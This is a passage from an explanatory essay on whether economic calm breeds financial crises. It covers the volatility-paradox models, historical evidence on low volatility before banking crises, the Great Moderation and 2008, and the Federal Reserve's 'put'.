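These models explain how banks react to volatility, but they do little to explain why an economy with only small shocks has crises at all. *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2014) addresses that question with an economy in which "experts" run machines and buildings better than "households" do. In the worked example, a unit of capital produces 11 a year with experts and 7 with households. Experts therefore borrow from households to own more capital than they could buy with their own money. Experts stand for both banks and the businesses that borrow from them.

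Two assumptions matter most. Experts can issue debt but cannot sell shares, because outside investors want them to have their own money at stake. Experts are also slightly less patient than households, so once they have a comfortable equity cushion, they pay further profits to themselves instead of saving them. Everyone in the model knows that crises can happen.

The state of the economy depends on one number, the experts' share of total wealth. When experts hold all the capital, this gives their leverage:

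leverage = 1 / experts' share of wealth

When the share is high, experts absorb a small loss by paying themselves less for a while, and the price of capital stays the same. After a run of losses they have already cut payouts to nothing, so the next loss makes them sell capital to households. Households will buy it only at a lower price, which is another loss for every expert who still owns capital.

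The size of this second effect depends heavily on leverage. Suppose the price of capital falls by 0.1% whenever the experts' share of wealth falls by 1%. (This figure is invented, but the formula comes from the model.) A shock then destroys 1% of all capital. Experts with leverage of 4 lose 4% of their equity, their share of wealth drops by about 3%, and the price falls by 0.3%. That fall is a new loss, which produces a further fall of 0.09%, and so on. The general relation is:

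f = 0.1 × (leverage − 1)

total fall in price = f / (1 − f) per cent

With leverage of 4 the extra fall totals 0.43%, and with leverage of 8 it totals 2.3%, more than five times as much. At leverage of 11, f equals 1 and the falls never die out.

Crises last because experts rebuild their equity slowly, out of profits, while households run part of the capital badly and output is low. Some experts could still buy, but they hold back to have money left if the price falls further. Earlier models assumed that the economy was certain to recover after a shock, so a small discount was enough to attract buyers and the price never fell far. Brunnermeier and Sannikov drop that assumption. In their model the price can fall all the way to what households would pay if they had to keep the capital forever, and this possibility lowers the price long before it falls that far.

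### The volatility paradox

The volatility paradox is their name for what happens when outside shocks become smaller. One would expect crises to become milder in proportion. Brunnermeier and Sannikov separate outside risk, which is how much news about the productivity of capital ordinarily moves its value, from internal risk, which is the extra movement in its price that comes from people adjusting their positions. They then solve the same economy for several levels of outside risk:

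| Outside risk | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' leverage in normal times | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Internal risk at its peak | 6.6% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Share of time in which households hold some capital | 14% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Average wait, from normal times, until experts start selling | 24 years | 32 years | 26 years | 3 years |

(The leverage row follows from the experts' share of wealth, and the wait is in years if the model's interest rates are annual.)

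When outside risk falls to a hundredth of its starting level, peak internal risk hardly changes. Experts respond to the calm by paying out more and keeping a thinner cushion, so a smaller shock can start a crisis. This is strong theoretical support for the weak claim that calm makes people take more risk, and the effect does not depend on mistaken beliefs or the hope of rescue.

The table doesn't prove the middle claim, though writers often cite the paradox as if it did. The worst volatility is about as bad in a calm world as in a rough one, but the share of time in which experts have had to sell falls from 14% to 3%. When outside risk falls from 10% to 5%, the wait for a crisis gets longer. Crises come sooner only when outside risk is tiny, and they must then be very short, because the share of time spent in them stays at about 3%. In this model, calmer conditions reduce the number of bad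 years, though by less than one would hope.

The increase in leverage also depends on cheap borrowing. Brunnermeier and Sannikov solve a second version of their model in which experts pay an extra percentage point of interest for each unit of leverage above 1. Leverage in normal times is then about 1.4 whether outside risk is 10% or 0.1%. The extra interest is steep, since the experts' discount rate in the example is only one percentage point higher than households'. Still, the result suggests that calm raises leverage most where lenders don't charge more as leverage rises.

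This is why better risk sharing can make the system more fragile. Suppose each expert can have a private disaster, such as a factory fire, and lenders must then pay to check that the capital is gone. They pass this cost on, so borrowing is expensive and experts borrow little. Now let experts insure one another, as banks do when they pool mortgages or trade credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower fails. The private disasters average out, loans to experts become safe, and the extra cost vanishes. With outside risk at 10%, leverage in normal times rises from 1.4 to 2.1, and with outside risk at 1% it rises from 1.4 to 6.4. But the experts can't insure one another against a shock that hits all of them, and they now face it with less equity. Brunnermeier and Sannikov still think such contracts always help if regulators also make sure that experts keep an adequate cushion.

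### Quiet markets and panics

Mendo (2020), in *Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox*, adds panics to a similar economy and gets a stronger result. He agrees that calmer conditions raise leverage and make each shock spread further, but finds that this never outweighs the calm, so ordinary ups and downs become smaller or stay the same. However, the economy becomes more exposed to a panic, which is in effect a bank run on the experts.

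A panic can succeed only if experts could not repay their debts after selling all their capital to households. Suppose experts own capital worth 100, for which households alone would pay 80. If the experts owe 70, they can repay even in a panic, so lenders have no reason to start one. If they owe 85, a panic would leave them unable to repay. Low volatility increases their debt. It also raises the current price of capital, so the price could fall further. This vulnerability is not visible in day-to-day figures, because experts still have enough equity to absorb ordinary shocks, output is high and prices are stable. Mendo finds that as outside risk declines, the economy spends more of its time vulnerable to panics in this way and less of its time safe from both panics and ordinary shocks.

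His result supports the middle claim in theory, for one kind of crisis. It also shows a problem with the obvious remedy, a fixed cap on leverage, which hardly restrains experts in good times but binds hard in a downturn, when their equity has shrunk, and so slows the recovery. The best cap in his model applies while experts have moderate or ample equity and loosens when they have little. Brunnermeier and Sannikov likewise favour rules that make banks build up equity in good years and let them use it in bad ones.

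### Two centuries of volatility and crises

Models can show that a mechanism is possible. To test whether crises follow calm in practice, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer assembled the 60-country dataset introduced earlier, which covers about 3,700 country-years and 259 banking crises. The data run from 1800 to 2010 for Britain and the United States and cover shorter periods elsewhere. The crisis dates come from Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who count the closure, merger or public takeover of a financial institution as well as large-scale government help to an important one, so a rescue can also be recorded as a crisis.

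For each country and year they calculated the standard deviation of monthly share returns after inflation, over the twelve months ending in June of the year before a possible crisis. They stopped in June to keep the first signs of the crisis out of the measure. They then compared volatility with the country's own slowly moving trend, which they estimated using only data up to that year because nobody at the time could have used later data. They split the gap between actual and trend volatility into a "high" part and a "low" part. If the trend is 20% and volatility over five years is 17%, 16%, 18%, 21% and 19%, the low part averages 2 percentage points and the high part averages 0.2.

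Danielsson and his co-authors found that, after allowing for income, inflation, public debt and political institutions, low volatility predicted crises but the level of volatility did not. The effect was strongest when they averaged over five years. It was about two-thirds as large for a single quiet year, and by eleven years it was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that people need a few years of calm to change their behaviour, and that after a decade or so the calm has become normal and no longer prompts extra risk-taking.

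They report that when volatility is one percentage point below its trend, the probability of a crisis rises by 1.01 percentage points. For a country whose trend is 20%, this means volatility averaging 19% over the five years, not 19.8%. The probability is the chance that a crisis begins in a given year, which averages 2.89% across the sample. Volatility one point below trend raises it to about 3.9%, or from one crisis every 35 years to one every 26. By the same estimate, volatility three points below trend would raise the chance to only about 7% a year.

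A common test of a warning signal is how often it rates a year in which a crisis began as riskier than a year in which none did. Low volatility does so 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On the sample that the economists Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor used to study credit booms, the figure is 80% for low volatility alone and 85% for low volatility and credit growth together.

The result held up when they changed the way they measured volatility, the trend and the list of crises, and it was stronger in developed countries (1.4 points) than in emerging ones (0.6). But several of their own checks suggest caution:

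- Before 1914 they found no significant effect, though they had only 239 observations and stock markets mattered much less then.
- In a sample of 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, they found no significant effect with either of two lists of crises.
- They could not rule out that unusually high volatility raises the risk of a crisis by as much as unusually low volatility does. The estimate for high volatility was 0.66 points, but too imprecise to separate from zero or from 1.01.

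A further check groups the crises into 48 episodes and compares volatility in the five years before each one with its trend. Volatility averaged 0.53 points below trend, which is just significant at the 5% level. However, it was below trend in only 27 of the 48 episodes, and the average depends on six of them: Argentina in 1989, 1995 and 2001, Indonesia and Mexico in 1994, and Peru in 1999. Without those six, the average is 0.18 points above trend. Dropping only the most favourable cases is a harsh test, and the main regressions use far more information. But in Argentina and Peru, years of extreme inflation had probably pushed the trend very high, so volatility there may have been below trend without being low.

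Danielsson and his co-authors also tested whether calm leads to more borrowing. In 37 countries since the 1960s, credit to households and companies rose further above its trend after low volatility. In 31 countries since the 1980s, financial-sector leverage did the same, even after they controlled for credit growth. The credit test uses 875 observations and the leverage test only 118, so the evidence for the value-at-risk route in particular rests on much less data than the 211-year span suggests.

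These tests bear on the weak claim and the crisis regressions on the middle one, but they don't fully connect the two. Danielsson and colleagues estimated the effect of calm on lending and, separately, its effect on crises. They didn't measure how much of the effect on crises comes through lending, although they write in their summary for the Federal Reserve that the chain from low volatility through lending to crisis holds in the data. For the link from lending to crises they rely on others, including Schularick and Taylor, whose evidence for it is strong.

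### Growth-at-risk

Even two centuries contain few banking crises, so another approach is to look at the low end of ordinary growth forecasts. Growth-at-risk, which applies the idea of value-at-risk to a whole economy, is the rate that growth should fall below only one time in twenty. A forecaster might expect growth of 2% next year and put growth-at-risk at −1%.

*The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk* (Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates how financial conditions, meaning how cheap and easy it is to borrow and raise money, affect growth forecasts for 11 advanced economies over different horizons. Financial conditions affect the bad end of the forecast more than the middle. When conditions are easy, the risk of a bad outcome is lower in the next few quarters and higher later on, with a larger later increase if credit has been growing quickly relative to output. A 2018 draft that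 also covered 10 emerging economies found the same trade-off, and a presentation from that year gives the forecast range as one to twelve quarters.

In such a trade-off, easy conditions might raise growth-at-risk from −1% to 0% for next year but lower it from −1% to −2% for the year after. A government that watched only next year's risk would conclude that easy conditions were simply good. The middle claim predicts this sort of pattern, which appears in ordinary recessions as well as in banking crises.

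Easy conditions might precede bad years only because something else, such as a boom, produces both. Adrian and colleagues address this with granular instrumental variables. The method generally uses events that are specific to a few firms and not caused by the state of the economy, but that move the whole market because the firms are so large. Adrian and colleagues conclude that easy conditions do cause the later risk, whereas the volatility study establishes only prediction and infers the cause from theory.

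The pattern doesn't settle the strong claim, even though it sets an early benefit against a later cost. The one-in-twenty growth rate doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are, and those account for most of the cost of a crisis.

### Why markets were quiet

None of these studies identifies what made markets calm. A country can have five calm years because nothing bad happened to it, because regulators stopped banks from taking big risks, or because its central bank cut interest rates every time share prices fell. Volatility would look the same in all three cases, and so would the leverage that a value-at-risk rule permits, but what happens next could be quite different. If the calm was luck, the next bad shock will have its full effect. If the central bank produced the calm, it may be able to step in again, or interest rates may already be too low to cut.

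From the late 1940s to the early 1970s, under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, governments regulated financial markets heavily and restricted the movement of money between countries. Share prices were much less volatile than they had been between the wars, and the crisis list that Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer use has no banking crises in the 1950s and 1960s. This is the best example in their data of a long calm without disaster, but it gets almost no weight in their main estimate because their regression includes a separate term for each decade, and a decade in which no country had a crisis then adds no information about the effect of volatility. When they removed the decade and region terms, so that those years counted, low volatility still predicted crises, but the coefficient was about a quarter smaller.

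The theory has the same gap. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's experiment, outside risk falls without any action by a central bank. Growth-at-risk comes closer to policy because a central bank can ease financial conditions directly. But conditions also ease when investors become more confident, and an instrument built from events at large firms does not isolate either cause. Testing stabilization itself would require cases in which a central bank is known to have produced the calm, and an estimate of what markets would have done without its action.

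## The Great Moderation and the crisis of 2008

The Great Moderation was the long stretch of steady growth and low inflation that began in the United States in the mid-1980s. Central bankers claimed some of the credit for it, and the worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed it. People who think that stability breeds instability therefore cite it more than any other case. But economists disagree about what produced the calm, and the 2008 crisis is evidence about the effects of stabilization only if stabilization produced that calm.

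### How much calmer the economy became

Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, and McConnell and Perez Quiros (2000), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, independently dated the fall in the volatility of US output growth to the first quarter of 1984. McConnell and Perez Quiros found that the variance of quarterly growth was more than four times as high before that date as after it, so volatility, measured by the standard deviation, roughly halved. Bernanke (2004), in *The Great Moderation*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, cited the same halving and added that the volatility of inflation had fallen by about two-thirds.

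Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, measured growth over four quarters instead of one:

| | 1960–69 | 1970–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of US growth (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

More than half of the fall in volatility from the 1970s to the 1990s only returned it to its 1960s level. If the economy had simply returned to normal after a bad decade, McConnell and Perez Quiros would expect to find a second break in the years before 1984, but they found none. Gadea Rivas, Gómez Loscos and Pérez Quirós (2020), in *The Great Moderation in historical perspective*, also found a real change. They used a century and a half of data and identified two lasting falls in volatility, one at the end of the Second World War and one in the mid-1980s.

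Not everything became calmer during the Great Moderation. Stock and Watson tested 168 economic series and found that about 40% of them became steadier between 1983 and 1985, with some of the clearest falls in volatility in house-building and durable goods. They found no such change in the main index of American share prices, and long-term interest rates stayed as volatile as in the 1970s. The stock-market crash of October 1987 and the collapse of technology shares after 2000 both happened during this period. Value-at-risk limits allow more leverage when market prices are less volatile, so twenty years of steady output did not mean that these limits loosened throughout.

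### Policy, structure or luck

One group of explanations for the Great Moderation concerns the structure of the economy. Computers helped firms avoid piling up unsold stock, services replaced some manufacturing, and better credit markets let households borrow when their incomes fell instead of cutting spending. Another explanation is that the Federal Reserve's policy improved. During the 1970s the Fed raised interest rates by less than inflation rose, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms. After 1979, under chairman Paul Volcker, it raised them by more than inflation rose. A third possibility is luck, meaning that the shocks hitting the economy became smaller.

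To separate policy from luck, Stock and Watson estimated a small model of the economy for 1960–78 and again for 1984–2001. The model has equations for spending, inflation, commodity prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and the shocks are the movements that the equations leave unexplained. They then combined the Federal Reserve's rule from one period with the shocks from the other, keeping the rest of the model as it was in the early period. The results are standard deviations of growth:

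| | Shocks of 1960–78 | Shocks of 1984–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's rule of 1960–78 | 2.54 | 1.59 |
| Federal Reserve's rule of 1984–2001 | 2.41 | 1.50 |

Better policy would have done little to stabilize the economy of the 1970s, while smaller shocks would have produced most of the later stability even under the old policy. Under one plausible set of model settings, policy explains 14% of the fall in variance. Other plausible settings give 10–25%, though the abstract of Stock and Watson's 2002 draft put policy's share at 20–30%. They attribute another 20–30% to steadier productivity and commodity prices, and 40–60% to smaller forecast errors whose source they could not identify. They call both of these shares luck, but the second is whatever the model could not explain.

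Bernanke argued that such methods understate the role of policy. Economists cannot observe shocks directly, and policy can change what their models record as a shock. If people trust the central bank to control inflation, firms do not pass a jump in oil prices on to customers as they did in the 1970s, so the same jump looks like a smaller shock. The objection is sound, but Bernanke did not estimate how large this effect is, and he admitted that several of the channels he proposed had been little tested.

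He also cited the fall in volatility in other rich countries at about the same time, when their central banks had changed course in similar ways. The evidence on timing is mixed. In *Has the Business Cycle Changed?* (2003), Stock and Watson found declines across the G7 economies but at different dates. An earlier version of McConnell and Perez-Quiros's paper reported that no other G7 economy became steadier when the United States did.

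Bernanke said in his speech that better monetary policy was "probably" an important source of the Great Moderation, though not the only one, and that there was no consensus on the causes. He warned that volatility might return to the levels of the 1970s if luck was the main cause. He said his own view "makes me optimistic for the future", because he was confident that central bankers would remember the lessons of that decade. Later writers often cite the speech as a boast that the authorities had tamed the economy, but Bernanke did not claim that financial crises were over. He did not discuss household debt or leverage, however, and he listed the growth of financial markets among the changes that might have made the economy more stable. The economist Robert Lucas had made a bolder claim in 2003, when he told the American Economic Association that economists had, for practical purposes, solved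 the problem of preventing depressions.

Even if Bernanke was right that policy helped produce the calm, he was mostly praising the control of inflation. To achieve that, the Federal Reserve had to raise interest rates, and it accepted a deep recession in 1981–82. A critic's argument against rescues requires the calm to have come from a different kind of policy, one that cushioned losses.

### The growth of debt before 2008

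Household debt in the United States was about half of a year's GDP in the mid-1980s, about 70% in 2000 and close to 100% in 2007. Economic calm could have contributed in two ways. If recessions are rare, fewer borrowers lose their jobs and default, so lenders can accept smaller down payments. Low inflation also brings low interest rates, which let a household borrow more for the same monthly payment. A payment of $1,000 a month repays a thirty-year mortgage of about $97,000 at 12%, close to the going rate in 1985, and about $167,000 at 6%, a typical rate twenty years later. A family that borrows the larger amount owes 72% more but is still a hedge borrower in Minsky's terms, because the payment is no harder to meet. It is more exposed to a fall in house prices, however, if it used the larger loan to pay more for the same kind of house.

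Borrowing can also produce calm, which makes the correlation between the two hard to interpret. If households borrow to keep spending when their incomes dip, output varies less. Stock and Watson considered this explanation and concluded that changes in financial markets did not match the timing and size of the fall in volatility in 1984. Borrowing could still explain some of the later calm.

The other main evidence for the claim is the leverage of securities dealers. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure in September 2008 set off a panic, reported leverage of about 24 in 2004 and about 31 at the end of 2007. At 31, a loss of just over 3% on its assets would have wiped out its shareholders' equity. Quiet markets in 2004–06 could have permitted this increase, because lower volatility reduces measured value at risk and so lets a firm hold more assets within the same value-at-risk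 limit.

But dealers' leverage did not rise steadily during the Great Moderation. The US Government Accountability Office compared four of the largest securities firms and found that three had higher leverage in 1998 than in 2006. Adrian and Shin also found that value-at-risk at large firms was steady before the crisis, which means that value-at-risk limits gave dealers little extra room to borrow. Their data explain why dealers cut back so sharply once the crisis began better than they explain the build-up.

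### Rival causes and calm countries

At least four other developments could have led to the same debts.

- Securitization let lenders bundle mortgages and sell them to investors. A lender that sells a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay, and can use the proceeds to lend again.
- Foreign capital flowed in. By 2006 the United States was borrowing nearly 6% of GDP a year from abroad, and foreign central banks in particular bought government and mortgage-agency bonds, which lowered long-term interest rates.
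- Regulation was weak. Many of the lenders that made the riskiest mortgages were not banks and had no federal supervisor checking their books. Jensen, Petrella and colleagues (2017), in *Leverage and Deepening Business Cycle Skewness*, describe how deregulation in the early 1980s had already opened the way to smaller down payments.
- Investors neglected housing risk. They thought a pool of mortgages from many states was safe because house prices rarely fell everywhere at once.

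The neglect of housing risk is partly another form of the argument from calm. Suppose two regions each have a 10% chance of a housing slump. If the slumps are independent, both happen together 1% of the time. If they share a cause, such as easy credit, the chance of both could be as high as 10%. Records from the decades after the Depression contained no large nationwide fall in house prices, so they could not show which figure was right. However, this neglect depended on calm house prices rather than steady GDP.

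The other three causes could have operated in a more turbulent economy, and the timing of the rise in debt fits them better. Household debt rose by about 20 percentage points of GDP in the sixteen years to 2000 and by nearly 30 in the next seven. If calm was the main cause, it is hard to see why its effect strengthened so late, since Danielsson and colleagues found that the link between low volatility and crises disappeared by eleven years. A change around 2000 is a more likely cause, and the trade in securitized risky mortgages grew fastest around then. Bankers' pay and the hope of rescue may also have mattered.

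Australia and Canada provide a rough check. Australia had no recession between 1991 and 2020, and by 2007 its households owed slightly more relative to GDP than American ones, but none of its big banks failed in 2008. Canada also had a long calm and rising household debt, and it went through a recession in 2008–09 without a banking collapse. In both countries borrowing rose in calm conditions, which fits the weak claim, but it did not lead to a banking crisis.

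Australia and Canada had tighter control over their banks. Canada limited a bank's assets to about 20 times its capital and required banks to insure mortgages with small down payments. Risky mortgages of the American kind were a small part of lending in both countries. But neither country is a clear example of calm without rescue, because the Australian government guaranteed bank debts in October 2008 and the Canadian government bought insured mortgages from banks to supply them with cash. Australia also benefited from Chinese demand for its minerals. In Japan, by contrast, industrial output was steady in the 1980s, and a property crash and a long banking crisis followed.

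### Do long expansions end in deep slumps?

If calm generally led to disaster, the longest expansions ought to end worst. These are four of the longer American ones since the Second World War, with the rise in unemployment from its low point to its next peak:

| Expansion | Length in months | Rise in unemployment afterwards (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–69 | 106 | 2.7 |
| 1982–90 | 92 | 2.8 |
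| 1991–2001 | 120 | 2.5 |
| 2001–07 | 73 | 5.6 |

The shortest of the four expansions came before by far the worst slump. Length and strength also prove to be poor guides in more careful tests. Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found in *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?* (2016) that a long postwar expansion was no more likely to end in the next month than a short one. If the chance of a recession starting is 2% every month, for example, an expansion lasts about four years on average, but one that has lasted ten years faces the same 2% as one that began last spring.

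In *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, Stéphane Dupraz, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson studied whether larger booms are followed by larger recessions. The title comes from Milton Friedman, who compared output to a string stretched along the underside of a board and plucked downwards from time to time. The string springs back further after a harder pluck, but the size of the rebound does not affect the next pluck. Similarly, when American unemployment rises more in a recession, it falls more in the recovery, but the size of that fall does not predict the size of the next recession. This evidence suggests that larger booms do not lead to larger recessions.

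Both results count against a simple version of the middle claim, but they rest on few cases. The United States completed only eleven expansions between 1945 and 2007, so a modest effect of an expansion's age could easily go undetected. Rudebusch's test also covers only when a recession starts, not how severe it is.

### Debt and the shape of the business cycle

In *Macrofinancial History and the New Business Cycle Facts*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2017) assembled data on advanced economies over more than a century. The ratio of credit to GDP was nearly stable for roughly the first hundred years, then surged in the last forty. They found that economies with more credit have somewhat steadier output but a greater risk of very bad years.

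Jensen and colleagues found the same change over time within the United States. They measured it with skewness, which shows how lopsided growth is. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from mean growth, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the minus signs and gives large deviations most of the weight, so skewness is negative when big falls outweigh big rises. Before 1984 the average cube was −2.8 and the standard deviation 3.07, giving a skewness of about −0.1. Afterwards the figures were −6.9 and 1.75, giving about −1.3. The fall in volatility alone would have brought skewness only to about −0.5. The rest of the change came from larger falls relative to rises.

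Jensen and colleagues also measured how violent each recession was by dividing the total fall in output by the recession's length. On this measure the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 look much like earlier ones. When they then divided by the normal volatility of the period, the average rose from 1.2 before 1984 to 2.9 after. This overstates the change, because volatility had fallen so much that a recession of unchanged size would score about 75% higher. Most of the remaining increase must come from the recession of 2007–09. They do find that growth became more lopsided across the G7, but those countries all went through the same global slump.

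One explanation is that borrowers face a limit tied to the value of what they own. Suppose a household has a house worth 100 and has borrowed the maximum, half its value. If the price falls by 10%, the limit drops from 50 to 45 and the household has to repay 5. If it had borrowed up to a limit of 90% of the value, it would have to repay 9 and would cut its spending by more. When the price rises, the household may borrow more but does not have to, and the larger its limit, the less likely it is to need the extra. Higher leverage therefore makes booms smoother and slumps deeper. Real mortgages are less strict, since a bank cannot demand part of its money back just because the house has lost value. The limit affects people who are buying, refinancing or running a business on secured loans.

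Jensen and colleagues say that rising leverage cannot account for the whole Great Moderation. The leverage explanation does fit a finding they cite from Gadea Rivas and her co-authors, that the economy became steadier because of changes in expansions rather than milder or rarer recessions. Gadea, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós found in *Great Moderation and Great Recession* (2018) that output volatility stayed low after the crisis, although Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation* describes the events of 2007–08 as breaking the calm. They also found that low volatility goes with slower recoveries.

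A slow recovery can lose more output than a sharp recession. An economy that stays 2% below its potential for eight years loses 16% of a year's output, even if its growth is steady throughout. Low volatility after 2008 is therefore poor evidence that the country was better off. Stabilization may, however, have prevented large losses. *Changes in Business Cycles*, a survey of the American record, credits postwar policy with longer expansions and the absence of severe depressions, but also attributes some of the remaining booms and recessions to policy.

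The results on the length of expansions are compatible with the results on debt. In a hypothetical set of two long expansions and two short ones, borrowing might have paid for one of each. If a slump reduces output by 5% after a debt-financed expansion and by 2% after any other, the average loss is 3.5% after both long and short expansions. Sorting the expansions by length would then show no difference in the slumps that followed, even though slumps were two and a half times as deep after the debt-financed ones.

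A 2013 study by Jordà, Schularick and Taylor found that deeper recessions follow expansions with faster credit growth, even when no financial crisis occurs, as Jensen and colleagues report. Jensen and colleagues get the same result from their model. In the published version of their paper (2020), they compare two expansions of equal size and find that the slump is deeper if easier credit caused the boom.

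Comparing American counties helps to separate the effects of debt from those of economic calm. All counties had the same central bank and lived through the same national calm, so that calm cannot explain why the recession was worse in some than in others. Their debts, however, differed. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that the recession was worse in counties where households had more leverage beforehand, and Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found larger job losses where firms had more. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because counties with heavy debts may also have had bigger housing bubbles or weaker industries.

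If calm always led to debt, and debt to slumps, calm would predict slumps. The American results suggest a looser link, with some long expansions involving a great deal of borrowing and others not. This does not contradict Danielsson and colleagues, whose finding about banking crises rests on the volatility of share prices. Rudebusch, and Dupraz and his co-authors, measured the age and strength of expansions instead, and share prices can be volatile during a strong expansion, as they were in the late 1990s. Banking crises also differ from recessions, and most of the eleven American expansions ended without a banking crisis.

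## The central-bank put

Economists disagree about whether central banks produced the Great Moderation. Their response to a stock-market crash is much easier to observe, because central banks cut interest rates and announce it. A central-bank put is the expectation that a central bank will again ease policy when asset prices fall far enough. The name comes from the put option, a type of financial contract.

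### What a free put does

A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, whatever the market price is. Suppose a share will be worth either 130 or 70 next year, with equal chance, so its average value is 100. If its owner also holds a put at 90, they can sell the share for 90 when it falls to 70, which raises the average to (130 + 90)/2 = 110. The put is worth 10 on average, and the owner would normally have to pay about that much for it.

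If the put costs nothing, its owner gains by choosing assets with wider swings:

| Possible values | Average without the put | Average with a free put at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 or 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 130 or 70 | 100 | 110 |
| 150 or 50 | 100 | 120 |

Without the put, a cautious investor would choose the asset in the top row. With it, the asset in the bottom row earns 20 more on average and cannot fall below 90. This is moral hazard, because whoever provides the put bears the rest of the loss.

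A free put also makes it easier to borrow. If we ignore interest, lenders who insist on full repayment in every case will lend at most 70 against the share worth 130 or 70, so a buyer who pays 100 needs 30 of equity and has leverage of 3.3. With a floor at 90, lenders will lend up to 90. Buyers who care only about the average will bid the price up to 110, so they need 20 of equity and have leverage of 5.5. If everyone believes in the floor and it turns out not to exist, the share falls from 110 to 70 in the bad case, instead of from 100 to 70, and the lenders also lose 20.

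Miller, Weller and Zhang (2002), in *Moral Hazard and the US Stockmarket*, used a mistaken belief of this kind to explain why American share prices had risen so high. Investors were demanding an unusually small risk premium, the extra return they want for holding a risky asset. Robert Shiller had attributed this to a psychological bubble. Miller, Weller and Zhang suggested that the Federal Reserve intervened only when prices fell, and that investors wrongly concluded that they were insured against losses.

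### How it differs from a contract and from ordinary policy

A central bank has no contract with investors. It sets no price at which it will act, and they can't sue if it does nothing. Its help is also indirect, because a lower interest rate supports share prices but doesn't guarantee any particular level. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate eleven times in 2001, from 6.5% to 1.75%, yet American shares lost almost half their value between March 2000 and October 2002. They lost more than half in 2007–09, when the Fed cut its rate by about five percentage points.

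Ordinary stabilization can look like a put. When share prices fall, households are poorer and spend less, so even a central bank that cares only about jobs and inflation will cut rates. The difference is in how the bank responds to good news. If it trims gains as much as losses, the share worth 130 or 70 might become one worth 120 or 80. The average is still 100, and investors gain nothing from wider swings. If it cushions the fall and leaves the boom alone, the share is worth 130 or 80, the average is 105, and investors gain from wider swings. A central bank could produce this result without intending to protect shareholders.

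Writers also use the term for two different things. *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?* (2020), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, defines the "Fed put" as an expectation that many investors hold. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) uses it for the Federal Reserve's habit of easing after shares fall. The moral-hazard argument depends on the expectation, since a habit nobody had noticed could not lead anyone to take more risk in advance.

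### Greenspan's cuts and his defence of them

On 19 October 1987, two months after Alan Greenspan became chairman of the Federal Reserve, American shares lost about a fifth of their value in a day. The next morning the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply cash to the financial system, and it lowered interest rates over the following months. No recession followed. By early 1989 the Federal Reserve's main rate was well above its pre-crash level.

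The cuts of 1998 are harder to explain as ordinary stabilization. After Russia defaulted in August and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in September, the Federal Reserve cut rates three times in seven weeks, although unemployment was only about 4.5% and the economy was growing quickly. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index more than tripled between October 1998 and March 2000. But enthusiasm for the internet would probably have produced a boom anyway, and the Federal Reserve had reversed all three cuts by November 1999.

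The phrase "Greenspan put" appeared in the newspapers near the top of that boom. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen trace it to a *Financial Times* article of February 2000, which credited the phrase to analysts at Merrill Lynch and listed as examples 1987, the American banking troubles of 1990, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the events of 1998. The Mexican example fits poorly, since the Federal Reserve raised rates in February 1995, when that crisis was only weeks old.

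Greenspan defended the policy in 2002, arguing that a central bank cannot be sure a boom is a bubble until it bursts, and that raising rates enough to burst it early would probably cause the recession everybody wanted to avoid. He concluded that the central bank should wait and soften the aftermath. Cato Institute's *Subprime Monetary Policy* calls this the Greenspan Doctrine and blames it for a new moral hazard in financial markets. The doctrine is one-sided, like a put, because it prescribes easing after a crash but no tightening during the boom.

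Greenspan justified the very low rates of 2003 differently. In *Reflections on central banking* (Greenspan, 2005), a speech near the end of his time as chairman, he explained that the Federal Reserve had thought a serious deflation, or sustained fall in prices, very unlikely, but cut rates anyway because the damage would have been so great. With invented numbers, a 5% chance of losing 20 is an average loss of 1, which is worse than a certain loss of 0.5 from slightly higher inflation. Share prices had been rising for months by then, so the Federal Reserve was not responding to a crash. But critics connect these low rates with the housing boom more than they do any of the earlier cuts.

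In the same speech, Greenspan gave a warning similar to Minsky's. Years of stability may have encouraged investors to accept lower risk premiums, he said, and this had pushed up the prices of shares, bonds and homes. Owners can borrow against the higher prices, but if investors become cautious again, prices fall and the debts remain. For this reason, he said, long periods of low risk premiums have tended to end badly.

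He did not connect this with his own policy. He credited the economy's flexibility for its mild response to the crash of 1987, the fall in shares after 2000 and the attacks of September 2001, and did not mention the rate cuts that followed each of them. If he was right, the cuts mattered little and investors had little reason to rely on them. But if the cuts helped, some of the stability that lowered risk premiums came from the Federal Reserve.

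### How the Federal Reserve responds to share prices

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen measured the habit. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Federal Reserve's main rate, has eight scheduled meetings a year. For each interval between meetings, they calculated how much more shares returned than short-term government debt. They left out the days around each meeting and nearly all the days on which the committee changed rates outside a scheduled meeting. Rate changes also move share prices, and including those days would have mixed that effect with the committee's response to share prices.

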